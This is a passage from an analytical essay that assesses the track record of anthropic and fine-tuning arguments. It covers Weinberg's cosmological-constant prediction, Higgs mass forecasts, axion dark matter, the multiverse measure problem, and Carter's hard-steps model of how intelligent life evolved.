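Where our universe fell in this range depended on how large an object must be to produce astronomers, which nobody knew. If it takes something like the bright inner part of the Milky Way, the values that observations then favoured were only 1 to 4 per cent of the average. If it takes a group of galaxies, they were 3 to 15 per cent. Our universe's value therefore already looked low, though still partly within the likely range. Martel and colleagues said in advance that the argument would fail if the true value proved to be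 more than a hundred times smaller than the average. They added that a likely value could support the existence of a multiverse but could never confirm it.

### What astronomers already suspected

Weinberg's 1987 argument looked wrong almost from the start. In 1986, Edwin Loh had published a survey that counted galaxies at different distances. He used it to estimate Ω(Λ), the vacuum energy density as a fraction of the total density that would make space flat, and got 0.1, with an upper error of 0.2. *Naturalness* (2022) quotes Weinberg's conclusion that if the constant really was so small, "the anthropic principle does not explain why it is so small." He did not adjust his argument to fit the measurement, which counts in his favour, and the measurement later proved misleading.

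By the mid-1990s, though, several kinds of evidence pointed to a positive Λ. The clearest came from the oldest stars, which appeared to be at least 12 billion years old. Marcy (2024), in *Evidence of Dark Energy Prior to its Discovery*, combines the measurements available by 1995 and finds that a universe with no cosmological constant would have been only about 10.7 billion years old. A positive Λ removes the conflict because the universe would have expanded more slowly in the past and so taken longer to reach its present size. Marcy calculates that the probability of a zero constant was already below a few per cent.

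Krauss and Turner (1995), in *The Cosmological Constant is Back*, proposed a flat universe with Ω(Λ) of about 0.7, almost exactly the modern value, and cited arguments for a cosmological constant going back to 1984. Ostriker and Steinhardt reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Cosmic Concordance*, with a range that Martel and colleagues summarise as 0.65 ± 0.1. Both pairs looked for the model that best fitted the ages of stars, the clustering of galaxies and the microwave background, and neither used anthropic reasoning. The expansion of a universe like the one they proposed would have to be accelerating. Turner remembers in *Particle Dark Matter in the 1980s and 1990s* (2026) that the reception of his paper with Krauss was mildly positive and that it took third prize in an essay competition.

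So Garriga and Vilenkin's phrase "total surprise" describes the mood better than it describes the evidence, which was mixed. Early supernova results in 1996 suggested that Ω(Λ) was below 0.5, and Martel and colleagues left those results out as too preliminary.

Weinberg's 1987 idea came before nearly all of this evidence, so it deserves more credit as a prediction than the 1997 calculation does. That calculation came before the decisive measurement, but it was a response to "persistent hints" that the vacuum energy was up to three times the matter density, and it tested whether such a value was likely. It was therefore partly a prediction and partly an explanation of something astronomers already suspected. Krauss and Turner gave a better estimate of the number itself.

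### How much the discovery was worth

In 1998 two teams of astronomers announced that distant exploding stars, type Ia supernovae, were fainter than they would be if the universe's expansion were slowing down. The results implied an Ω(Λ) of about 0.7. In a talk in February 2000, Weinberg used the model from his work with Martel and Shapiro to calculate that 5 to 12 per cent of observers should find a value that low or lower. He calculated these percentages after the discovery, though writers often credit them to the joint paper. He described the measured value as "a little low, but not implausibly so", and called the result encouraging, though not a proof.

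Vilenkin, in *Anthropic predictions*, goes further and presents the case as a successful prediction that shows anthropic models to be testable. His argument is strong on whether Λ is zero. Most physicists expected it to be, and a theory that requires Λ to be zero gives a positive value no chance.

The case is weaker against people who did not know what to expect. Suppose someone in 1987 had thought that Λ was equally likely to fall in any of the 120 powers of ten between the observed value and the estimate from quantum theory. They would have given the tenfold range around the value we measure a chance of about 1 in 120. The distribution that Martel and colleagues calculated puts roughly 10 to 20 per cent of observers in that range, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the anthropic theory is between about 10 and 25. This is respectable evidence, but it is far less than the 120 orders of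 magnitude that people often mention when discussing Weinberg's success, and it depends on the distribution being right.

### Counting the observers again

Since 1987, astronomers have found galaxies at much higher redshifts, when matter was denser, and *Cosmology and Gravitation* uses them to raise the galaxy limit from 550 to about 4,000 times today's matter density. If we were equally likely to observe any value below the limit, the chance of one as low as 2.3 would be about 0.4 per cent with the old limit and 0.06 per cent with the new one. Bousso (2007), in *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant*, agrees that the observed value then seems surprisingly small, but points out that a discrepancy of a factor of a thousand is much better than one of 10¹²³.

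Martel and colleagues gave a better answer by comparing our value of Λ with the conditions under which *typical* galaxies form, since the earliest galaxies are rare and contribute few observers. But the prediction then depends on exactly how the number of observers falls as Λ rises, which researchers have since tried to work out in several ways.

Under Weinberg's rule, our value of Λ is a little too low. Starkman and Trotta (2006), in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ*, instead weighted each universe by the total number of observations its inhabitants could ever make. A universe with a smaller Λ leaves its inhabitants more resources and time, so this rule strongly favours small values and makes a value as large as ours extremely improbable. A graph in *Cosmologists expose flaws in anthropic reasoning* (2006), a news report on the work, shows the same result for three assumptions about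 when intelligent life emerges.

One objection to Starkman and Trotta's rule is that a civilisation that measures Λ a trillion times shouldn't count a trillion times over, because we want to know what a typical observer sees. This objection is much weaker if a long-lived universe also contains more observers, and not only more measurements per observer. Starkman and Trotta concluded that the anthropic principle cannot explain Λ without a fundamental reason to prefer one weighting. That seems too strong, since some weightings are more reasonable than others, but they did show that the prediction does not hold up when its assumptions change.

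Other researchers kept the idea of counting observers and improved the astrophysics. In 2018, Luke Barnes and colleagues ran detailed simulations of galaxy formation with Λ between zero and 300 times the observed value. Sorini and colleagues, who review this work, report that the result depended little on whether observers appeared a fixed time after their star formed, late in the star's life, or more often around stars rich in heavy elements. It depended far more on how the simulated universes were weighted against each other. When Barnes and colleagues gave equal weight to equal amounts of matter, the chance of a value as low as ours was about 2 per cent. When they counted only the region that a single observer could in principle affect or be affected by, the chance rose to between 73 and 90 per cent. Choosing between such weightings is known as the measure problem, and cosmologists have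 not solved it.

In 2022 Boon Kiat Oh and colleagues followed simulated galaxies much further into the future, to nearly 100 billion years. They found a median cosmological constant 8 times the observed value and a 13 per cent chance of a value as low as ours. This supports Weinberg's argument slightly more than his own estimate did.

Sorini and colleagues got a much worse result. They replaced the simulations with a mathematical model that followed star formation indefinitely and covered values of Λ up to 100,000 times our own. They assumed that the number of observers is proportional to the fraction of ordinary matter that ever turns into stars. In our universe this fraction will eventually reach about 23 per cent. It peaks at 27 per cent when Λ is a tenth of the observed value, so our universe turns nearly as much of its matter into stars as any value of Λ would allow.

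The anthropic argument, however, needs star formation to drop sharply when Λ is not much larger than ours, and in this model it drops slowly. A large Λ stops big structures from forming, but the smaller clumps that do form are dense, so their gas cools quickly and they make stars efficiently, mostly in the far future. The fraction falls below 5 per cent only when Λ exceeds 100 times the observed value. With a flat prior, there are so many more universes at high values that they outweigh this decline. The median observer should find a Λ 539 times ours, and only about 0.5 per cent of observers should find one as low as ours.

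On these figures, only about 1.5 per cent of observers would see a value in the tenfold range around ours. The likelihood ratio favouring the anthropic theory over the view that all 120 powers of ten are equally likely then falls below 2, so the theory loses most of its advantage.

The 0.5 per cent estimate is provisional. The model does not explicitly include the jets from giant black holes, which heat gas and can shut down star formation. Sorini and colleagues acknowledge that including them might reduce the number of stars at high Λ and improve the agreement with the observed value. But the model also lets star formation continue without limit, and a cut-off would make the agreement worse. Part of the difference from earlier results may come from the range of Λ each study examined. The most likely value in Sorini and colleagues' model is about 800 times ours, while Oh and colleagues simulated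 universes only up to 100 times our value and Barnes and colleagues up to 300. Even among studies that use a flat prior and weight universes by matter or stars, estimates now run from 0.5 to about 13 per cent, so Weinberg's range of 5 to 12 per cent was too narrow.

Weinberg thought anthropic selection could also solve the second puzzle, why the densities of vacuum energy and matter are similar now. In Sorini and colleagues' model, we live at an ordinary time in the history of our own universe, when about 32 per cent of the stars that will ever form have done so. But if Λ were 100 times larger, it would take 20 billion years for half of all stars to form, and by then vacuum energy would be about 10¹⁴ times as dense as matter. Typical observers in such a universe would not see similar densities, so selection for times with plenty of stars cannot explain why we do unless something else also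 favours a small Λ.

All these calculations vary Λ and hold the other constants fixed. Martel and colleagues thought this was safe because the permitted range of Λ is so narrow that other constants should hardly vary across it. But if the other constants vary independently, the limit on Λ changes too. The limit is proportional to δ³, so a universe whose early patches were ten times more pronounced could form galaxies with a Λ a thousand times larger. Smolin thinks this greatly weakens the argument. In *Anthropics and Myopics* (2007), Maor, Krauss and Starkman likewise conclude that Λ can be linked to life only under restrictive assumptions. Defenders can reply that they are asking only what Λ should be *given* the other constants we observe, which is a legitimate question but a narrower one than why our universe has the constants it does.

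### A prior that would rescue the prediction

The prediction can still work if small values of Λ are more common in the multiverse than a flat prior implies. Suppose the energy scale *E* of the vacuum is evenly distributed instead. Since Λ is proportional to *E*⁴, equal intervals of *E* correspond to much smaller intervals of Λ near zero, and the prior for Λ becomes proportional to Λ^(−0.75). With this prior, Sorini and colleagues find that the chance of a value as low as ours rises from 0.5 to 39 per cent. An exponent of −0.9 would raise it to 65 per cent, putting our value above the median, while an exponent of −0.1 would raise it only to 1 per cent.

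This shows why choosing a prior after the measurement doesn't help the anthropic argument. A theorist could make a wide range of values look typical by changing a single exponent, so finding one that fits our value is not evidence of anything. Sorini and colleagues make the same point about their own example, for which they know of no compelling theoretical reason. If a theorist before 1998 had given the exponent −0.75 a one-in-ten chance of being right, only about a tenth of the improvement in fit could count in favour of the anthropic theory. None of it counts if the theorist first thought of that exponent in 2024, when the value was already known.

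This prior is also doubtful because it becomes infinite at Λ = 0 and so treats zero as special, whereas Weinberg argued for a flat prior on the grounds that zero is not special. Nor does this prior make sense if Λ can be negative, and in string theory, a leading source of ideas about the multiverse, negative values arise more naturally than small positive ones.

A theory of the multiverse could settle the matter by implying a particular prior. Garriga and Vilenkin tried this in 1999 with a model in which the vacuum energy depends on a field that starts at different values in different regions. They found that the prior need not be flat, even across the narrow range that permits galaxies, and called Weinberg's assumption a conjecture. Weinberg replied that the prior is flat in a large class of such models. Neither side could show which kind of model describes nature. The flat prior is therefore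 still the right one for judging the record, if only because Weinberg and his colleagues committed themselves to it before they knew the answer.

### If dark energy is changing

All of this assumes that the acceleration comes from a true constant. Cosmologists use the broader term "dark energy" for whatever causes it, and some recent evidence suggests that its density changes over time. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona has mapped millions of galaxies to trace the history of cosmic expansion. In March 2025 its team reported that its measurements, combined with data from the microwave background and supernovae, favoured a dark energy that is now weakening. The preference ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations depending on which supernova dataset the team used, short of the 5 that physicists usually require before they announce a discovery.

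The highest figure relied on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey. Later in 2025 the survey's researchers recalibrated their measurements, and the preference fell from 4.2 to 3.2 standard deviations. A compilation from September 2026 contains 2,884 supernovae, but a larger sample does not by itself remove calibration errors.

The limit from galaxy formation would change little if dark energy varied over time, because it depends only on whether dark energy was weak enough while galaxies were forming. *Limitations of anthropic predictions for the cosmological constant Λ* (2008) notes that the argument stays nearly the same if dynamic dark energy replaces the constant.

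Changing dark energy would not solve the original problem either. The usual models, known as quintessence, involve a field whose energy gradually declines as the universe ages. Weinberg pointed out that adding a constant of the size that quantum theory suggests would ruin any such model, so physicists would still have to explain why that constant is absent. They also have to adjust the field's own energy to match the density of matter at about the present time. An anthropic argument could be applied to either the missing constant or this match.

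A clear change in dark energy over time would weaken the prediction of a likely value more. In the models discussed by Weinberg and by Garriga and Vilenkin, the field changes so slowly that its energy is practically constant, so a clear change would rule them out in that form. The number that astronomers measured in 1998 would also be the present strength of something temporary rather than the cosmological constant. The true constant could be negative, or exactly zero as most physicists originally thought. Weinberg would then lose his clearest success, expecting a positive constant when others expected none.

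## What has fine-tuning reasoning achieved elsewhere in physics?

A constant of nature is fine-tuned for life if life could exist only when the constant lies in a narrow range. The cosmological constant is the best-known example, but physicists have made similar claims about the masses of particles, the amount of dark matter and the unevenness of the early universe. None of these claims has matched Weinberg's success with the cosmological constant. They have led to several explanations of numbers that physicists already knew, one precise prediction that was wrong, and a few recent models that future observations could contradict.

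### Two examples

The Higgs field gives elementary particles their masses. Its strength in empty space is 246 billion electronvolts (GeV), which sets what physicists call the weak scale. The obvious guess from quantum theory is about 10¹⁷ times larger.

Agrawal, Barr and colleagues (1998), in *The anthropic principle and the mass scale of the Standard Model*, worked out what would happen if this strength, *v*, differed from its actual value, *v*₀, while the other constants stayed the same. Quark masses rise in proportion to *v*. The down quark is heavier than the up quark, so the neutron, which contains more down quarks, gains mass faster than the proton. When a neutron decays into a proton and an electron, it releases about

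2.5 × (*v*/*v*₀) − 1.7 MeV

In our universe the decay releases 0.8 MeV. Pulling a neutron out of a typical nucleus takes about 8 MeV, so neutrons in typical nuclei don't decay. If *v* were five times its actual strength, the decay would release nearly 11 MeV. Neutrons would then decay even inside nuclei, and hydrogen would be the only element. Life also needs *v* not to be too small. By the same formula, the energy becomes negative when *v* is below about 70 per cent of its actual strength, and the proton in a hydrogen atom would then absorb its electron and turn into a neutron.

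Some patches of the early universe were denser than others by about one part in 100,000. Max Tegmark and Martin Rees estimated in 1998 that life needs this figure to lie between one part in a million and one part in 10,000. In a much smoother universe, gas would not collect into stars. In a much lumpier one, galaxies would be so crowded that passing stars would keep disturbing planets' orbits.

Whether a range like this counts as narrow depends on which values were possible, and nobody knows that. Sandora (2025), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, finds that the observed unevenness is typical if every power of ten is about equally common. But he adds that many theories of the early universe make very large or very small values much more likely.

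Both ranges also come from changing one constant while holding the rest fixed. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology*, cites a calculation by Anthony Aguirre in which several cosmological parameters vary together. The number of Sun-like stars then has more than one peak, and some of the peaks are far from the values in our universe. *Naturalness* gives a more drastic example, a universe with no weak nuclear force. Particles there can have mass without the Higgs field, so the limit on the field's strength no longer applies.

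Nobody has shown that observers could arise in such a universe. Even if the habitable region is larger than it first seemed, it may still be a tiny part of the possibilities. So the objection weakens predictions based on a limit on one constant more than it weakens the general claim that most combinations of constants would produce lifeless universes.

### Does fine-tuning point to many universes?

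Suppose the constants take random values and only a small fraction of the possible values permit life. A single universe would then be very unlikely to permit life, but with enough universes, some almost certainly would. Our existence therefore seems to favour many universes over one.

Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares the cosmological constant to a dart that has landed absurdly close to the centre of the board. The dart's position is less surprising if the player threw a vast number of darts at a board made of concrete everywhere except around the centre, so that darts landing elsewhere could not stick.

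The philosopher Ian Hacking objected in 1987 that reasoning of this kind can commit an "inverse gambler's fallacy". You commit it if you walk into a room, see someone roll a double six, and conclude that they have probably been rolling for a long time. The roll you saw had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six, however many rolls came before it. Hacking applied this objection only to theories in which universes follow one another in time. In 2000 Roger White extended it to theories in which universes exist side by side. He argued that having more universes raises the chance that *some* universe permits life, but not the chance that *this* one does.

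The usual answer is that Hacking's visitor would have seen the roll whatever it was, whereas nobody could have observed a lifeless universe. The machine that creates observers in rooms shows how much this matters. Suppose it now rolls two dice in each room and creates an observer there only if they land on double six. There is either one room or a hundred, with even prior odds, and you find yourself in a room. The chance that anyone would exist was about 3 per cent with one room and about 94 per cent with a hundred. Under SSA, which discards the cases where nobody exists, the odds are about 34 to 1 in favour of a hundred rooms. Under SIA, which also takes account of how many observers there would be, they are 100 to 1.

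White would reply that if the dice in some other room had landed on double six, somebody else would exist there, and that would not have helped *you* to exist. This would be a good reply if you knew which room you were in. If your door were numbered 17, and room 17 existed on both hypotheses, SIA would bring the odds back to even. But we have no such label for our universe. "This universe" just means whichever one we turned out to be in, so using the phrase adds no information.

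White's objection therefore seems to fail, but the reply to it has problems. If every roll created an observer, the odds would still be 100 to 1 under SIA, but they would fall to 1 to 1 under SSA, where the rarity of life matters. SIA favours many universes whether or not life needs special constants, so fine-tuning adds nothing, and the Presumptuous Philosopher problem returns. Of the two rules, only SSA makes fine-tuning itself evidence for a multiverse, and SSA has its own problem with reference classes.

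A designer who wanted life would choose constants that permit it, but this explanation makes our observation likely only because we have put the designer's wishes into the hypothesis. It also gives no reason to expect one permitted value rather than another. Alternatively, the constants may be a brute fact, with no further explanation. This is a reasonable position if nobody can say how probable the other values were, although it becomes harder to accept as the coincidences become more extreme. Janssen considers it for the cosmological constant and finds the number too striking to accept without an explanation. Choosing between design, brute fact and a multiverse depends heavily on prior probabilities that nobody knows how to assign. Predictions are easier to judge, and only the multiverse has much of a predictive record.

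### The Higgs boson and supersymmetry

Physicists already knew the value of *v* when they derived the limit on the weak scale, so the limit was not a prediction. It also follows from the existence of elements heavier than hydrogen, without any assumption about life. It is still a fairly good explanation. If *v* varies across a multiverse and the other constants do not, observers will find it within a factor of about five of our value, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded that our value is reasonably typical of the permitted range.

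Later physicists used the same idea to predict what the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would find. In a theory called supersymmetry, every known particle has a heavier partner. Without such partners, the Higgs field stays weak only if enormous contributions to its energy cancel almost exactly. (Particle physicists call this fine-tuning too, whether or not life depends on it.) Partners with masses up to about 1,000 GeV would remove the need for this cancellation, so many physicists expected the LHC to find them.

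Arkani-Hamed and Dimopoulos (2004), in *Supersymmetric Unification Without Low Energy Supersymmetry*, pointed out that the cosmological constant seems to require an even more extreme cancellation, which supersymmetry does not explain. If anthropic selection accounts for that cancellation, it might account for the Higgs as well. In their illustration, which uses invented numbers, string theory allows 10⁴⁰ kinds of universe with light partners and 10²⁰⁰ with very heavy ones. Only one universe in 10¹⁵ in the second group has a suitable Higgs field, but that still leaves 10¹⁸⁵. The first group is so small that it probably contains no universe with a small enough cosmological constant. Observers would therefore find themselves in the second group, despite the extra coincidence it requires.

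In this model, now called split supersymmetry, the partners of quarks and electrons are far too heavy for any collider to produce, while the partners of the force-carrying particles remain near 1,000 GeV. One of these lighter partners, the gluino, should last unusually long before it decays. The model also predicted a mass of roughly 120 to 150 GeV for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the Higgs field.

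In 2012 the LHC experiments discovered the Higgs boson, which has a mass of about 125 GeV. They have found no supersymmetric partners, and they have ruled out long-lived gluinos up to roughly 2,000 GeV. Arkani-Hamed and Dimopoulos deserve some credit for giving a reason in advance why the partners of quarks might not turn up, when the standard argument implied that they should. Finding those partners at the LHC would have refuted their model.

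But the particles that would have confirmed split supersymmetry have not appeared either. The prediction "near 1,000 GeV" is vague enough that they could be just out of reach, so their absence would seriously damage the theory only if a more powerful collider also failed to find them. The correct Higgs mass is also weak evidence. According to *A Finely-Predicted Higgs Boson Mass from A Finely-Tuned Weak Scale* (Hall and Nomura, 2009), the existing theory of particles already required a mass between about 110 and 190 GeV if it held up to very high energies. Narrowing that 80 GeV range to 30 GeV gives a likelihood ratio of less than 3.

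Hall and Nomura made a much riskier forecast. They assumed that anthropic selection sets the weak scale and that *all* the partners are extremely heavy, at around 10¹⁴ GeV. At that energy, supersymmetry restricts how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself. From this restriction, they used known physics to calculate down to ordinary energies and predicted a Higgs mass between 128 and 141 GeV. For a wide class of models, they predicted a mass at the top of that range, 141 ± 2 GeV. They wrote that finding this value would show that the Higgs field is tuned by at least 20 orders of magnitude, and that a multiverse was the only known explanation for such tuning.

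The measured mass is 16 GeV lower, eight times the stated uncertainty, so the forecast failed. The bottom of the range missed by only 3 GeV, and Hall and Nomura had said that a mass near 128 GeV would also be strong evidence for a multiverse. They discussed values near 112 and 190 GeV as possible evidence too. A match deserves less credit when a forecast names several values, and the measured mass did not clearly match any of these. Theorists can bring the range down to 125 GeV by making the partners less heavy, but they would be doing so after the measurement.

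If a mass of 141 GeV would have been evidence for the multiverse, then by Bayes' theorem any other mass must be evidence against it. But the failed prediction is only weak evidence, because a multiverse does not imply 141 GeV without many further assumptions about supersymmetry. The calculation itself does not involve observers.

There were also so many forecasts that at least one was likely to be close. *Higgs-mass predictions* (2007), a list that its compiler kept adding to, includes 118, 124, 140, 150, 253 and 306 GeV, and some papers gave two values. Late in 2009, Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich made one of the closest predictions, 126 GeV, using a theory of gravity that does not involve a multiverse.

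### Axion dark matter

Dark matter outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one, and nobody knows what it is. One candidate is the axion, a hypothetical light particle that would explain a puzzling symmetry of the strong nuclear force. Hall and Nomura note that anthropic selection can't explain the symmetry, because life apparently doesn't need it. Physicists therefore need something like the axion to explain it, even if there is a multiverse.

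*Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters* (Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues, 2006) used the axion to explain the amount of dark matter. The amount depends on the axion field's starting angle. If the field formed before or during inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe, each region got its own angle at random. For small angles, the density of dark matter is proportional to the square of the angle, so a density 100 times lower requires an angle ten times smaller, and only about a tenth as many regions will have an angle that small.

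Galaxies have trouble forming with too little dark matter, and with too much they become so dense that stars disturb one another's planets. Tegmark and colleagues combined these effects with the random angles and found that the dark matter density seen from stable solar systems should arguably be close to the one we observe.

This argument is better constructed than most. The theory of the axion supplies the prior, whereas Weinberg and his colleagues had to guess theirs for the cosmological constant. The argument also depends on observers, because without them there would be no reason to look only at regions with stable solar systems. But it explains a density that astronomers had already measured, and that density doesn't favour axions in particular. Sandora calculated the chance of seeing a proportion of dark matter no higher than ours under several theories, including some without axions,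 and got between 42 and 59 per cent for all of them.

Tegmark and colleagues made one prediction about the future. If physicists discover a WIMP, a heavier type of dark matter particle, they should expect WIMPs and axions to make up comparable amounts of dark matter. Finding that WIMPs make up all the dark matter would therefore count against the argument. So would evidence that the axion field formed after inflation, because the axion density would then be the same everywhere, leaving no variation for anthropic selection to act on. Nobody has yet detected either particle.

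### Counting in an infinite multiverse

Predicting a constant's value from a multiverse requires knowing how common each value is, and in an infinite multiverse this may have no definite answer. Many cosmologists think that inflation, once started, always continues somewhere. Each place where it ends becomes a "pocket universe" that may have its own constants. There would be infinitely many pockets, so any property that occurs at all would probably occur infinitely often.

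Smeenk uses whole numbers to explain the difficulty. If you count them in the usual order, half are even. But if you take two odd numbers for every even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), you still reach every number eventually, yet as you go on, only about a third of the numbers you have counted are even. Neither order is wrong, and the share of pocket universes with a given cosmological constant depends on the counting order in the same way. Cosmologists call a rule for counting them a measure, which gives the measure problem its name.

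One natural rule is to count everything that exists by a certain time and let that time grow without limit. Inflating space grows so quickly that new pockets always vastly outnumber older ones, so under this rule observers who live 13 billion years after their own big bang would be far more common than observers at 13.7 billion years, which is roughly our position. Cosmologists rejected the rule for this reason. Other rules measure time by how much space has expanded, or count only what lies near a single path through the multiverse. With the single-path rule, the answer depends on where the path starts. Another problem is that some theories predict an endless number of Boltzmann brains.

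Smeenk doubts that solving the measure problem would help much. Even with an agreed measure, cosmologists would still have to justify treating us as a random draw from it. They would also have to decide which universes contain observers, and discovering a new habitable combination of constants could reverse which of two theories is favored. If several measures are allowed, a theorist whose prediction fails can keep the theory and change the measure.

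Smeenk also argues that selecting for observers can make very different theories look alike. Cosmologists originally valued inflation because it explains why the early universe was so uniform. A rival theorist could say that an infinite universe began in a random mess, and that observers exist only in the rare parts smooth enough for galaxies. Anyone who accepts anthropic selection for the cosmological constant can't easily reject it here, even though it weakens the original case for inflation. Smeenk concludes that successful anthropic predictions show only that a multiverse is compatible with what we observe, though he calls Weinberg's result a striking success compared with the failure of other approaches.

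In *Physics, Philosophy, "Observers" and Multiverses*, Banks (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of measurement. He finds it reasonable to say that life needs galaxies and that some multiverse explains the cosmological constant, but he thinks no experiment will ever test a detailed model of such a multiverse.

This pessimism is mostly justified, but it goes slightly too far. Observation did eliminate the rule that counts by time, so a theory combined with a particular measure can fail. But when the combination fails, we can rarely tell whether to give up the theory or the measure.

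### Two models that could fail

Sandora's paper is the tenth in a series of attempts to make the multiverse testable through the conditions for life. We don't yet know whether life needs photosynthesis, a large moon or a particular ratio of carbon to oxygen. What we assume about each changes which universes we expect to contain the most observers, and so how typical our own constants look. If astronomers and biologists eventually learn what life needs, and our constants turn out to be very atypical given those needs, that would be strong evidence against the multiverse.

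In one example, Sandora assumes that life needs light of roughly the Sun's colour and a suitable carbon-to-oxygen ratio, and that life is more common on planets that receive more starlight. Once the calculation allows for differences in star formation, the chance of seeing gravity as weak or strong as ours is only 0.4 per cent. If asteroid impacts also helped life to begin, the lowest probability for any constant rises to about 21 per cent. On these assumptions, the multiverse hypothesis therefore predicts that asteroids, or something with a similar effect, helped life to begin.

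Sandora tried 34,074 combinations of assumptions and calculated nine probabilities for each. All nine were above 0.1 in only 1.4 per cent of the combinations, but that threshold is too strict. If the nine probabilities were independent, even a correct theory would fall below 0.1 on at least one of them more often than not. With a threshold of 0.01, 14 per cent of the combinations pass, which leaves a defender of the multiverse with more than 4,000 to choose from.

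The results about specific dangers are more useful. If supernovae make even 1 per cent of planetary systems in our universe uninhabitable, the chance of living in galaxies as dense as ours falls from 21 to 2 per cent in the example with asteroids. If they make 10 per cent uninhabitable, it falls to 0.4 per cent, because most observers should then live in sparser, safer galaxies. Evidence for certain flexible "grand unified" theories, which merge the forces of particle physics at high energies, would reduce the lowest probability to about one in a trillion. These figures depend on rough estimates and one particular measure, so a defender could still blame either of those.

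In *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, published in July 2026, Huang makes a prediction that astronomers could check sooner. In this model, the true cosmological constant is negative. An axion field supplies enough positive energy to outweigh it for a while, but every such universe eventually collapses. Huang weights each universe by the time observers have in it, from the formation of large galaxies until the field no longer outweighs the constant, which is typically a few tens of billions of years.

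In this model, an observer has about a 40 per cent chance of finding that matter makes up between 10 and 90 per cent of the energy in the universe. Matter makes up about 30 per cent of ours, so the model explains why matter and dark energy are comparable now. Changing the definition of when observation ends moves the chance only between 31 and 48 per cent. But the 10 to 90 per cent range is wide, and the 30 per cent figure was already known.

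The model's riskier prediction is that, in universes with about as much matter as ours, dark energy should stay nearly constant for a long time and then weaken at an accelerating rate. Better measurements of cosmic expansion would count against the model if they showed a true constant or a gradual decline. They would also count against it if they showed that the dark energy density increased in the past, because this kind of field cannot produce an increase.

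The model fits current data slightly better than a constant dark energy density does, but the evidence is weak, and a more flexible description in which the density first rises and then falls fits better still. The prediction came more than a year after DESI reported signs that dark energy is weakening, and Huang cites those results as part of the motivation. If accelerated weakening is confirmed, it will partly be evidence for the axion field itself, which could behave this way whether or not observers existed.

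In 2009, Hall and Nomura argued that if the anthropic solution is correct, dark energy must never change. Huang now uses anthropic selection to predict that it does change. Astronomers can probably find out which is right, but either result will agree with an anthropic model, so it will provide little evidence about whether there is a multiverse.

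## What have anthropic arguments shown about the origin of life and intelligence?

Anthropic arguments in biology concern planets and stars that astronomers can observe, so they don't require assuming a multiverse. Brandon Carter used one to argue that intelligent life is rare, based on how long it took to appear on Earth. His argument is ingenious but unproven. Other researchers have shown that life's early start on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems that life arises easily, because of a selection effect.

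### Carter's coincidence

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared the roughly 4 billion years evolution took to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth with the roughly 10 billion years for which the Sun burns hydrogen steadily. The first figure depends on the complexity of living things and the second on the weakness of gravity, so there is no obvious reason for them to be so close.

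Intelligent life would take some typical length of time to evolve on a planet like Earth that stayed habitable forever. If that time is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared when the Sun was young. If it is about the same, the match is an unexplained coincidence, because the typical time could have been anything from millions to trillions of years.

If the typical time is much longer, most such planets never produce intelligent life. On the few that do, it has to appear before the star fails, and its evolution will probably take a good part of the available time. Observers can only live on these planets, so they should expect to find, as we do, that intelligent life appeared late. Carter therefore concluded that the typical time is far longer than the Sun's lifetime and that civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

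### Deriving the time left

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through several hard steps, transitions so improbable that each would be expected to take far longer than a planet stays habitable. He later compared this to rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose a planet is habitable for a time *T*. A single hard step has a small, constant chance of happening each year, so if it happens at all within *T*, it is equally likely to happen at any moment. The chance that it is over by time *t* is then *t*/*T*. For *n* hard steps, the chance that all of them are over by time *t*, given that they all happen within *T*, is

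(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

The average time of the last step follows by integration:

∫₀ᵀ *t* × (*n* *t*ⁿ⁻¹/*T*ⁿ) d*t* = *nT*/(*n* + 1)

So the average time left at the end is *T*/(*n* + 1). You can picture the steps as *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*, cutting it into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length. The result is the same if the steps must happen in a fixed order, because that requirement reduces the chance of success by the same factor at every *t*.

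The formula doesn't depend on how hard the steps are. A step that would typically take 100 billion years leaves the same average gap as one that would take 100 trillion, so we can't use the fossil record to work out how hard a hard step was.

In 1983 Carter assumed that Earth would be habitable for about 10 billion years in total, with about 5 billion still to come. If intelligence required one hard step, the expected time left would be 5 billion years. With two steps it would be 3.3 billion, and with three it would be 2.5 billion. He concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the brain. This surprised him because he had expected many more. He saw that a larger number would fit if Earth were going to become uninhabitable long before the Sun burned out, but he called that idea ad hoc and preferred the smaller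 number.

Later climate models supported the idea Carter had passed over. The slowly brightening Sun will probably make Earth too hot, or leave too little carbon dioxide for plants, in about 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. Earth is 4.6 billion years old, so if it has 1.0 billion years left, *T* is 5.6 billion years and the formula gives four or five hard steps, compared with two or three if it has 1.9 billion years left. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007), he adopted the shorter time and raised his estimate to five or six hard steps.

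Carter deserves credit for seeing that the number of hard steps and the time remaining are linked, but he did not predict that the time would be so short. The timing is also weak evidence about the number of steps. With *T* at 5.6 billion years, our arrival date is only about 2.3 times more probable with five hard steps than with one. Our arrival date is also weak evidence that intelligence is rare. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), by the astronomer David Kipping, gives odds of only 3 to 2 that it is.

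### Are the steps evenly spaced?

The model also predicts that the gaps between hard steps are equal on average. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) collects the steps earlier writers proposed. The five most popular are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years. The shortest is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest 1.1 to 1.4 billion, depending on the dates used.

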